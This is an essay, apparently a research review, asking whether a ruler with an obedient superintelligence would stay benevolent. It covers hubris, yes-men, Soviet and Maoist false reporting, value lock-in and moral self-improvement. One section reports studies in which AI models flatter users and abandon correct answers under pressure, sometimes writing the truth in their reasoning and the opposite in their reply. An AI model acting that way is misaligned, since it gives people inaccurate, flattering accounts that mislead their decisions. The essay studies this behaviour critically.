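- being so sure of a moral cause that practical problems and costs stop mattering

A diagnosis of hubris syndrome requires at least three of its 14 symptoms, including at least one of the five unique to it. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. Their clearest cases included Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

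David Owen and Jonathan Davidson think leaders acquire hubris syndrome from holding power. It appears in people who seemed healthy before, typically after great success and years in office with few constraints, and it usually fades once they leave. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have more success and fewer constraints than any prime minister, and would never have to leave power.

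But Owen and Davidson diagnosed people from biographies and the public record, without examining them. Biographers know how events turned out, and if the invasion of Iraq had gone well, people might remember Blair's certainty as courage. Owen also wasn't neutral, since he had led a party that opposed Thatcher and had himself sharply criticised Blair over the war. The study had no comparison group of people who grew just as sure of themselves over the same years without running a country.

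Even if the syndrome is real, power may cause it indirectly, through flattery, and honest advice could then prevent it. Herd accepts that people tend to double down on bad decisions and avoid those who raise painful questions, but hopes that an AI's better advice would help. The symptoms also reflect overconfidence more than malice, so a hubristic ruler could go on wishing everyone well and still do something disastrous and permanent.

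### From fifteen minutes to forever

In the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, which took about 15 minutes including the instructions, leaders controlled the pay of one or three fellow students. Some differences between their position and a ruler's suggest that a ruler would behave better than they did, and others suggest worse.

The most important difference in the ruler's favour is abundance. The leaders could only get more money by taking it from someone, and they were most selfish when there was most to take. A ruler wouldn't need to take from others to get more, except for things that even a superintelligence can't copy, such as a particular person's company or obedience.

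Security probably makes people better too, but the experiments would mostly miss this effect. Herd predicts that people will improve when they stop being afraid, and the students weren't afraid to begin with. A president who has spent thirty years fighting off rivals might have many bad habits that he could drop once he felt safe.

The effect of time in power is harder to judge. In the second experiment, which lasted a single session, leaders whose power stayed the same were no more selfish after 15 rounds than at the start. Only those who gained power got worse. But hubris syndrome supposedly takes years to develop, so a ruler could still get worse over a longer reign. On the other hand, the thrill of being in charge might wear off after a decade. Nobody has studied anyone who held power for longer than a human lifetime, so predictions beyond that are guesses.

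Holding power permanently seems bad for the ruler's character. A student who feels ashamed of having cheated a classmate goes back to being an ordinary student the same day and has to get along with people again. A prime minister who loses an election also has to get along with people as an ordinary citizen. The ruler would have to do this only if they chose to give up power.

Harm is probably also easier to inflict when it is spread across many people. If leaders found it easier to take 20 points from each of three people than 60 from one, a ruler might accept a small harm to each of eight billion. The ruler would also not be a random student. Whatever got them into power may have favoured callousness, and if power reveals character, a ruler's character matters more than anyone else's.

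The largest gap in this research is that nearly all of the experiments measure selfishness, usually over small sums of money, whereas the worst fear about a ruler is cruelty. No ethics committee would now allow a proper test of whether power makes people want others to suffer. The best-known attempt is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners. He stopped it after six days because the guards had become abusive. But recordings and notes later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be harsh, and some guards behaved decently throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people act when they think they are doing what the person in charge wants than of how power affects the person in charge.

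## Would AI advisers tell the ruler the truth?

A ruler who stays well-meaning in power can still do terrible things if badly informed. Herd expects a superintelligence to solve this problem. Much of the optimism about such a ruler assumes that an honest adviser, always available, would help the ruler avoid famines, learn when critics have a point and grow as a person. But current AI systems often tell people what they want to hear. Human advisers do too, and some of their reasons would also apply to an AI.

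### Why subordinates agree with the boss

Suppose a boss sends an official to find out how much grain is growing in a remote district. She can't watch him work and will never see an independent count, so she can only check his figure against her own rough guess. To make him take the job seriously, she pays him a larger bonus the closer his figure is to her guess.

This works well if the official has no idea what she thinks. Her guess is probably near the truth, so his best chance of matching it is to count carefully. But suppose he counts 60 tons and then hears a rumour that she expects 100. He will no longer report what he counted. If he is sure the rumour is right, he will report 100. If he thinks it is only about as good a guide to her opinion as his own count, he will report about 80.

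This is the basic idea of Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). The official slants his report because of the same bonus that got him to do the work, not because he is afraid of his boss or trying to make her like him.

Even if the boss understands all this and discounts what he tells her, she can't tell whether a report of 80 means that he counted 60 and heard 100, or that he counted 80 and heard 80. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop bonuses, so that its workers at least have no reason to distort what they know. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports.

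In a blog post, *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that a boss who wanted good information would hide her opinion until the reports were in. Yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious, which is odd if the theory is right. Perhaps they want to show that they are in charge, or perhaps they have bosses of their own who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. A sole ruler would have no boss to impress, which should make it easier to listen, but the ruler might still enjoy being agreed with.

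### What fear hides

Subjects have a simpler reason to mislead a ruler, since the truth could get them killed. Ronald Wintrobe's *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) points out that dictators can command almost anything except knowledge of what people really think of them. The more people fear a dictator, the less they will say, so a dictator who gains power is less able to tell who might be about to revolt.

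Wintrobe gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and their envoys begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero decided that only the Greeks deserved to hear him. The story comes from Suetonius, who disliked Nero, but if it's true, Nero had some choice about who praised him, since he was dissatisfied with audiences in Rome and went to Greece to find ones he liked better.

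In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues turn Wintrobe's idea into a mathematical model. In the model, crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Suppose a ruler starts with a 30% chance of being popular. If crowds cheer unpopular rulers only 10% of the time, cheering raises that chance to 81%. If people are so frightened that they cheer unpopular rulers 90% of the time, cheering raises it only to 32%. The ruler then doesn't know whether a revolt is coming, but still has to decide whether to send out troops.

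Repression doesn't always make a ruler less safe in this model, because it also makes troops easier to send. But some rulers do guess wrong. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that his own party had assembled. The crowd jeered, and he looks astonished in the footage. He and his wife were executed four days later.

Vladimir Putin's advisers may also have misled him about Ukraine out of fear. In March 2022, a month into the invasion, the White House said they were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. American officials had an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible. Three days before the invasion, Putin had humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for giving a hesitant answer.

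A ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to worry about revolts. But a well-meaning ruler would still want to know whether people were happy, and people would still have strong reasons to say they were, even if they weren't. The AI could probably work out the truth from how they behaved and what they said in private, but it would have to watch them closely, which might itself make them unhappy.

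### Meat in Ryazan and grain in China

Herd's example of the "Ryazan miracle", in which a Soviet region promised to triple its meat production, fits the theory of yes-men even better than Herd's account suggests. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013), the region first promised 75,000 tons for 1959, 50% more than the plan required. The regional party chief, Aleksei Larionov, phoned Khrushchev to tell him. Three days later, one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000 tons, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, and Larionov agreed. So the impossible number seems to have come from the top, and the region then reported it as an achievement.

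The region actually produced about 60,000 tons. Officials bought nearly 40,000 more, some of it from shops in Moscow. They also counted cattle that farms hadn't delivered yet, including some that didn't exist, and sold meat back to farms so that the farms could deliver it again as new. The fraud left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before his dismissal.

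Officials in Moscow had received warnings. In April 1960 a local official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev and asked where the meat was. His district's party chief called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin and portrayed him as a drunkard. The chief also collected more than 60 signatures saying that Evtiukhin had made it up, and Evtiukhin backed down. Officials in Moscow had believed a similar group letter about another district, and one of them later asked how they could have doubted it when so many comrades had signed.

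Lying on this scale takes a lot of cooperation. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region with an equally overbearing chief, where officials cheated much less. He thinks this was because Kirov's officials had weaker personal ties and were less willing to risk lying for one another.

False reports did far more damage in China. In 1958, Mao punished colleagues who doubted the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, and promoted people who praised it. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials then competed to report the largest harvests. The highest reported rice yield rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September, far more than any field can produce. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their grain output that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and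 308% (Shandong).

Mao knew that officials were exaggerating the grain harvest. In November 1958 a vice-premier gave him an estimate that allowed for this, of 425 million tons, or 375 million in the worst case. The harvest was actually about 200 million tons. China's leaders worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, reduced the area sown with grain by almost a tenth, and exported more grain in 1959 than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues cite estimates that the famine killed between 16 and 30 million people, and some historians think it killed more.

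Fan and colleagues argue that Mao didn't know how bad the famine was until late 1960. They compare how much grain the central government made each province send away with how much provincial officials chose to sell back to hungry peasants. In 1959 officials were already selling more back in the provinces where the famine was worst, but the central government didn't start to favour those provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew how bad the famine was before the central government did.

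The pattern would look the same, though, if Beijing knew about the shortages but cared more about industry and exports, which is closer to what some historians believe. A few reports of shortages reached the central government in 1959. It told local officials to deal with the problem, and several months later they said they had.

When Mao finally became suspicious, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. An AI could have counted the grain, and Ryazan's cattle, in an afternoon. This big advantage supports Herd's claim that a superintelligence would prevent disasters that rulers don't want. But Mao had also shown everyone what he wanted to hear, and a ruler could do the same with an AI.

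### Training an AI to please

An AI has no career or family to protect, and it doesn't need a bonus to count carefully. But its developers face much the same problem as Prendergast's boss. They can't check every answer for accuracy, so they train the model partly on what people think of its answers. For example, they might show people two answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree with people even when they are wrong.

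OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users found that the new version praised almost anything, including absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later said that it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the parts of the training that limited flattery. The update had done well in a trial with a small number of users, though some of the company's own testers had felt that something was slightly off.

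Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much AI flatters people and how this affects them. They tested 11 models, mostly from around the time of GPT-4o, and found that the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

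Next, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a non-flattering one. After one conversation, those who had talked to the flattering AI felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. When other participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 21% to 28%.

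People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They had no way of knowing which kind they had, so flattery probably felt like good advice. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, which is worrying because a ruler would have better reasons than anyone to think that a superintelligence was objective.

Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions right after a short exchange, so their results can't show how people would behave after years of flattery. The effect might fade as people got used to the flattery, or it might build up.

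Developers train today's models on the opinions of many people, who don't all want to hear the same thing. An AI trained only on the ruler's approval could learn exactly what pleases one person. For instance, it might learn that the ruler sees through compliments but loves to hear that a decision was difficult and brave.

### Would a superintelligence stop flattering by itself?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd accepts that AI is highly sycophantic now and will be for a while. But he or she expects accidental sycophancy to become a minor problem before AI is capable enough to take over the world, because an AI that can invent new technologies and outwit everyone has to be very good at telling truth from fantasy. Herd thinks a superintelligence that flattered people without knowing it would be "a weak sort of ASI".

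Flattery has persisted as models have improved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions early research in which larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *SPINE* that recent models also give in under pressure. They started conversations with questions that contained a false assumption. A second AI played a user who was sure the assumption was true and made a new argument each time the model disagreed. The conversation ended when the model gave in or after 25 turns.

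| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include a few conversations, 8% at most, in which the model didn't start with the right answer. The models did better when the user defended a stereotype about a group of people, giving in 20% to 62% of the time. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but a ruler might well argue that long about whether a war was going well.

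Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, the reasoning still contained the right answer when the model gave in. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect waiting cars, DeepSeek's model started with the right answer and gave in on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain one.

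This is a problem for Herd's argument. A better grasp of the truth will help if a model flatters people because it gets the facts wrong, but these models often had the right answer and wrote something else, probably because their training had rewarded agreement. A more capable model with the same training might just flatter people more convincingly.

Herd could still be right for another reason. An AI that flatters a ruler who sincerely wants the truth isn't obedient, so developers who had built an obedient superintelligence would already have solved this problem. Accidental flattery is therefore mostly a worry about whether such an AI is possible.

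Suppose a ruler asks for complete honesty but gets upset whenever the AI provides it. The AI then has to decide whether the request or the reaction better reflects what the ruler wants. Current models seem to give a lot of weight to the reaction. Of the tactics simulated users tried, emotional appeals were the most strongly associated with a model weakening its position, which happened in 44% of the turns that used one.

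A ruler who did want the truth could test for flattery. Researchers sometimes give a model two people's accounts of the same quarrel separately and check whether it tells both of them that they did nothing wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used such pairs, among other tests, to compare responses from a company's app with responses from the same model accessed directly. The amount of flattery differed, so it depends partly on the settings around a model.

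The ruler could use the same trick by presenting a favourite plan as a rival's and asking what was wrong with it, though a superintelligence might see through this. Asking many copies of the AI for their opinions would be less useful, because they would probably all share the same fault. By contrast, the 60 people who signed the letter against Evtiukhin each had their own conscience, and any one of them might have refused to sign.

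### Flattery on request

An obedient AI would flatter a ruler who wanted flattery, and cousin_it, Herd's opponent in the written debate, thinks most rulers will want it. He argues that a wise AI couldn't restrain a ruler, because the ruler wouldn't accept an adviser that second-guesses them. In his view, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want the same from an AI. With such an AI, they could lose touch with reality, seeing themselves as more and more important and other people as less and less real.

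cousin_it's evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, in which the government refused to accept any restrictions on how it used the company's AI. The dispute concerned limits on use and not candour, so it supports his argument only in part, since a general can insist on an AI that never refuses an order and still want it to report honestly on how the battle is going.

Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember asking. Ordinary self-deception works because we don't notice ourselves doing it, but a ruler who had told an AI to "soften your framings" would know that its praise was worth less. Herd also thinks that deliberately blinding yourself is a kind of weakness we shouldn't expect from someone who seizes control of the world.

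Many requests that reduce an AI adviser's honesty sound sensible. A busy ruler could tell the AI to be encouraging, to stop repeating objections it has already made, or to raise problems only when it has a solution. The ruler might think of these as requests for a better tone rather than for lies or flattery, and so would not remember doing anything wrong. Even asking for warmth may reduce accuracy. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper reporting that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

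People also get used to arrangements they chose themselves. Someone who hides the bathroom scales in January knows why they did it, but by June they may just be in the habit of not weighing themselves. A ruler who softened the AI's criticism in the first year might hardly think about it by the fiftieth. And a ruler who sincerely believes that only they can save the world, like the kind described in earlier sections, would see silencing doubters as refusing to waste time rather than as weakness.

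Herd concedes some of this in a footnote. Leaders tend to collect flatterers, and because people habitually avoid painful questions, Herd expects rulers to explicitly tell their AI to be sycophantic, at least in the short term. Herd also allows that a ruler could find human flatterers and never ask the AI for the truth. This is in tension with the claim that self-blinding is unlikely, though Herd could reply that rulers are likely to blind themselves for a few years but unlikely to continue for a thousand.

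The strongest part of Herd's reply is that the ruler can always change their mind. To learn about the famine, Mao had to send his bodyguards across the country, and his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his home province before he understood how bad it was. A ruler with an obedient AI would only have to say "tell me honestly". One moment of doubt in a century could be enough for the ruler to learn the truth, as long as they hadn't ordered the AI to ignore such requests.

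One moment of doubt could also come too late. If flattery has convinced a ruler that a province is happy, the ruler has no particular reason to doubt it this year, and people there may die in the meantime. Herd's point about memory is therefore a better reason to expect the ruler to learn the truth eventually than to expect the ruler's subjects to be safe.

A ruler would probably be more likely to hear the truth about whether a bridge will stand up or a medicine will work than about how people feel. Few people want false information about bridges or medicines, because they will soon find out if it is wrong. A ruler with secure power would have less need for the truth about people's feelings, since being wrong about them would never have consequences for the ruler. Past rulers sometimes learned that they were unpopular when a crowd turned on them, as Ceaușescu did, but a ruler protected by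 an obedient AI might never find out.

### Steering the ruler without lying

Even an adviser who never says anything false has a lot of influence. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble, to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die, which is the same result. Both descriptions are honest, and an adviser has to choose some way to describe the options.

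Advisers may also slant their recommendations even when they want almost exactly what the ruler wants. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects. The two agree about the projects, but only the decision-maker sees any value in rejecting them all.

Suppose new drains would be worth 8 to the ruler, a new hospital 7, and doing nothing 5. The ruler doesn't know these numbers, has a low opinion of drains and would reject them. The adviser therefore recommends the hospital. The ruler gets 7 instead of 8, and both would have preferred the drains.

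A fully obedient AI wouldn't have this motive, because it would value inaction exactly as much as the ruler did. But an AI that had learned in training to get its advice accepted might well recommend hospitals.

An AI adviser's choice of what to mention probably matters more than its choice of words. A ruler who listens to reports for an hour a day might get through twenty subjects, out of billions that the AI could raise. Leaving things out can do as much harm as lying. In the 2025 draft of their study, Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. They suggest that this may be why people became less willing to apologise, an effect that an AI could have without saying anything false.

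At first, the AI's developers will decide what it brings up unprompted. One commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it imagined an AI that points out when the ruler contradicts something they said the day before and offers to help them resolve the contradiction. Another AI might tell the ruler, perhaps correctly, that they would be happier taking up Confucianism or Scientology. Both AIs would be honest and obedient, but after a century the two rulers might have little in common.

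Developers could do some good by building an AI that routinely mentions who will be hurt by a decision, as a good doctor mentions side effects without being asked. The ruler could order it to stop, but people often leave default settings alone. The developers would also be steering the ruler, however gently, and a suspicious ruler might have the feature removed for that reason.

Without such habits, an obedient AI has to judge what is important by the ruler's own standards, because it has no others. If the ruler loves cathedrals and has never thought about fish, the AI will report every crack in a cathedral roof but not that a new kind of fish farm is causing terrible suffering, because nothing the ruler has said or done suggests that they would want to know. The AI would tell them about the fish if they asked what they were overlooking that other people thought important. But it's hard to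 see why they would ask that if every report they had received seemed complete.

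## Would the ruler re-examine their values, and does that change people?

An honest adviser can't do much for a ruler who never asks whether they might be wrong. A failed plan raises questions of fact, but the ruler may never ask whether they should want something else.

In a comment on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Zach Stein-Perlman wasn't sure but suggested that even with an obedient superintelligence, Putin very probably wouldn't reflect, change his mind about anything crucial or make himself more intelligent. Stein-Perlman argued that people dislike changing their minds and may not listen to an AI that tells them something weird, contradicts their convictions or implies that they are bad people. Another commenter found this plausible but didn't think it was specific to Putin, since plenty of people in Britain, the United States and Switzerland have no interest in examining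 their values either.

Habryka had trouble imagining that Putin would stagnate for centuries or millennia unless he deliberately tried to. In Habryka's view, Putin isn't incompetent, understands the value of intelligence and information, and probably doesn't want to die, so he would have that long to improve himself as slowly as he liked. Habryka also thinks Putin is unlikely to ever want to become less intelligent, so the improvements would add up.

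One commenter replied that Putin could become much more intelligent without ever reconsidering his values. Generals and chess players can spend decades getting better at winning without asking whether winning matters. The commenter added that Putin might even want to lock in his present values, since doing so is rational by the standards of those values. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he wouldn't miss them afterwards. A ruler who loves their nation or their faith might likewise refuse a conversation that could talk them out of that love.

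Habryka is probably right that it takes effort to stay the same for a thousand years. But a ruler with an obedient AI could give a single order and leave that effort to the AI.

### How the process could end early

The third optimist, who posts as tsvibt, expects knowledge and the company of others to make a ruler kinder over thousands of years. One critic worried more about the first few weeks. Even if people do grow kinder over millennia, the critic argued, the ruler will make enormous decisions at the start, when they are least wise, and any of these could stop them from growing kinder.

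Some of those decisions would be careless. The critic doesn't think the average person is very responsible, and points out that only a fairly responsible person would think of asking an AI to make them more responsible. A ruler might think about the future of humanity for an afternoon, approve the AI's draft and move on to something more fun. Another commenter imagined a ruler who deletes their own empathy because it feels like a weakness at the time, and then has no reason to want it back. The same commenter suggested that Genghis Khan might order the AI to keep everyone in misery and then put himself into permanent bliss. He would then no longer be paying attention, and nobody else could cancel the order.

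Other early decisions would be self-protective. The critic said that they themselves are committed to human flourishing and would never ask a superintelligence to look for arguments against it. If the AI offered to look, they would tell it to shut up. The critic clearly enjoys thinking about ethics, so tyrants and the incurious aren't the only people who might refuse. tsvibt answered that the critic was probably confused about their own values and that an AI could explain why, but the critic had already said they wouldn't let it.

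tsvibt has a better answer to the worry about carelessness. If an order would have irreversible consequences that the ruler hadn't understood, and would have wanted to think about, then a properly obedient AI wouldn't just go ahead. It would stop and explain. That should prevent most accidents, including the deleted empathy. It wouldn't prevent a lock-in that the ruler understood and wanted, because an obedient AI that had explained the consequences and heard "yes, that's the point" would have to do it.

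In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that people don't typically lock themselves in against changing their minds, and that someone with secure power is unlikely to commit to a fixed path because it would mean giving up freedom. This is somewhat persuasive, because people often bind themselves to reassure someone else, as a borrower does by signing a contract, and the ruler has nobody to reassure.

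But people also bind themselves because they don't trust whoever will be making the decisions later. Monks take vows for life. The people who wrote West Germany's 1949 constitution barred any amendment from touching human dignity or democracy, because they had seen a German parliament vote away its own powers in 1933. A ruler with strong convictions could distrust their future self in the same way. Herd concedes in a footnote that some pressures favour "loose lock-in in the short term", meaning one that the ruler could still get out of.

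### Two competing chances

A commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it thought Herd was assuming the ruler has a tiny chance each day of asking the AI to help them become wiser. Over enough days, that request becomes nearly certain. But the ruler could first make some other strange request that reduces the chance of ever asking for wisdom to almost zero.

A simple model with illustrative numbers makes the objection clearer. Suppose each year there is a chance *a* that the ruler starts reflecting seriously and a chance *b* that they lock in their present values. The two can't happen in the same year, and whichever happens first prevents the other.

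Let *a* be 1% and *b* be 2%. The chance that reflection begins in the first year is 1%. There is a 97% chance that nothing happens that year, so the chance that reflection begins in the second year is 0.97 × 1%, in the third year 0.97 × 0.97 × 1%, and so on. These chances add up to *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 1/3.

Another ten thousand years of life would hardly change this result, because there is only about a 5% chance that neither event has happened after a century. If both events were ten times rarer, the ruler would take longer to settle, but the odds would still be one in three. Habryka's point that millennia are long is a good reason to expect one of the two events eventually, but not to expect reflection rather than lock-in.

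Herd in effect believes *b* is much smaller than *a*. If *b* were 0.1%, reflection would come first 91% of the time. Someone who shares Stein-Perlman's doubt might reverse the two numbers and get 9%.

The model leaves out many things, the most important being that the chances would probably change over time. A new ruler may still be frightened, may not understand the AI very well, and has to make many large decisions quickly. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 5% a year for the first ten years and 0.1% after that, while the chance of reflection stays at 1%. Reflection then comes first about 57% of the time, compared with 91% if the chance of lock-in were 0.1% from the start. Most of the risk of lock-in falls in those first ten years, even if the ruler lives for a million. It would therefore help a great deal if the AI asked the ruler to wait a decade before giving any irreversible order, and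 the ruler agreed.

People also differ in whether they would ever reflect. If half of all possible rulers would eventually reflect and the other half never would, the chance that the ruler ever reflects is one half, and more time would not raise it.

In the model, reflection and lock-in are also all or nothing. A real ruler might give up a grudge and keep a religion, or lock in the religion and stay open-minded about the rest. A ruler who starts reflecting also might not finish. They could come across a bad argument in the third year, find it completely convincing and lock in the conclusion. And if a ruler locked in fairly decent values, most people might be quite happy about it.

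Nobody can measure *a* or *b* for a ruler. But psychologists have studied whether ordinary people want to change their moral character, and philosophers have studied whether thinking about ethics changes what people do.

### Do people want to be better?

Most people would like to change something about themselves. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, mentions research in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure, such as extraversion or emotional stability.

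They are less keen on becoming more moral. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change on a range of traits, and put the same questions to 958 people who knew them well. Both groups were less interested in changes to honesty, compassion and fairness than in changes to anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The gap remained after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for the fact that people already scored well on the moral traits.

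People generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they were weakest, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits. So if the route to power favours callous people, the ruler may not be much more interested in becoming compassionate than anyone else is.

Jonathan Berman and Sun looked for the reason in four studies with 966 people in Britain, reported in *What's In It for Me?*. The participants didn't think moral traits were any harder to change than other traits. They mostly thought they were already very moral, and that other improvements would do more for their goals and happiness. In a London Business School article about the research, also called *What's in it for me?*, Berman adds that people compare themselves with the worst examples of bad behaviour and conclude that they aren't so bad. The ruler's worst examples would be people who held similar power, such as Stalin and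 Mao, so the ruler could very easily reach the same conclusion.

Berman also says that admitting you aren't as moral as you should be means re-evaluating your life, which is more painful than admitting you are disorganised. In a review of research on moral improvement, Leach and Iyer likewise conclude that the wish to see ourselves as good and consistent can outweigh the wish to become better.

Self-interest could make the ruler more benevolent, though. Sun, Wilt and Meindl (2023) asked 1,818 people to name one change that would make them more moral. The most common answer was to be more compassionate, and people were most motivated to make changes they believed would improve their own well-being. Herd expects the ruler to ask the AI how to become happy. If the true answer includes caring more about other people, the ruler might start to change for selfish reasons.

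The commenter who described the ruler's tiny daily chance of asking for wisdom doubted that a comfortable person would ask for it. In their view, people usually work on themselves because something in their lives feels wrong, and only after entertainment and shopping have failed to fix it. A superintelligence could provide distractions that never stopped working. Some people have used modern wealth and leisure to pursue moral progress, as someone living centuries ago might have predicted, but many more watch television.

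### Changing the core of yourself

Besides reflecting on their values, a ruler with a superintelligence could alter their own mind directly, perhaps with a drug that made them more empathetic.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people which of their traits they would enhance with a pill. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits in order of how fundamental people thought they were, with reflexes and rote memory at the bottom and empathy and kindness at the top.

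So a ruler may be willing to take a pill for memory but not one for kindness, as the commenter who replied to Habryka expected. But the same reluctance might protect a ruler's existing kindness. If people see empathy as part of who they are, they should also hesitate to delete it, which makes that scenario somewhat less likely. These pills were hypothetical, and people may have been thinking about side effects or seeming fake, neither of which need apply to a superintelligence's methods.

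The reluctance also depended on wording. When an advertisement described a pill as enabling people to be who they really are, rather than as enhancing them, they were at least as willing to enhance fundamental traits as other traits. An AI could probably get a ruler to reflect by describing reflection as a way to become more fully themselves, but it could describe a lock-in the same way.

People also tend to think that they have finished changing. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. This supports Herd's view that people change more than we usually assume. Underestimating future change also makes an early lock-in more tempting,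 because a ruler who thinks their values are final won't see that they are giving anything up.

### Preferring not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) showed how readily people avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone. In their basic experiment, a person could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

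In another version, people could still choose $6 or $5 for themselves, but they didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking the $6 was also better for the stranger. People could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the payments were in fact the same as in the basic experiment, the share of people who picked the equal split fell to 38%.

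Many people who had seemed generous must have been avoiding feeling selfish, since they took the money once they could do so without knowing whether it hurt anyone. A later meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) supports this, combining 22 such studies with more than 6,500 participants. About 40% of people chose not to know, and people were roughly 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could stay ignorant.

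People in Dana's experiment could gain a dollar by staying ignorant, which a ruler with unlimited wealth wouldn't need. But people avoid unwelcome opinions even when it costs them money. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2017) offered Americans a chance to win $10 for reading arguments against their own view of same-sex marriage, or $7 for reading arguments they agreed with. Nearly two thirds chose the arguments they agreed with, and liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to do so.

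A ruler may have a much stronger reason to avoid reflection than a dislike of annoying arguments, because reflection could show them that they have done serious wrong. Someone who had rivals killed while gaining power might have to conclude that they were a murderer. Someone who had ignored the fish farms for fifty years would find out that they had caused fifty years of suffering. The harm they would have to face grows with each year of delay, so they could become less likely to reflect over time. Herd would reply that people can face guilt more easily when nobody can punish them for it. That seems true of punishment by others, but much of the pain of guilt comes from oneself.

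### Do people who think about ethics behave better?

Ethics professors seem to behave about as well as the average professor, though we would expect them to behave unusually well if thinking about ethics makes people better. In their largest study, published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects on things like voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any issue. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that academic ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

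The ethicists did have stricter opinions on some questions. Sixty per cent of them thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in German-speaking countries in 2019, ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, although they reported eating less meat.

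This may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that reflection would improve a ruler. An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong still has to turn down the steak, but a ruler who decided that farming animals was wrong could tell the AI to make steak without animals and go on eating as before. Someone who can have anything should find it much easier to act on their beliefs, so the change in opinion is the more relevant finding.

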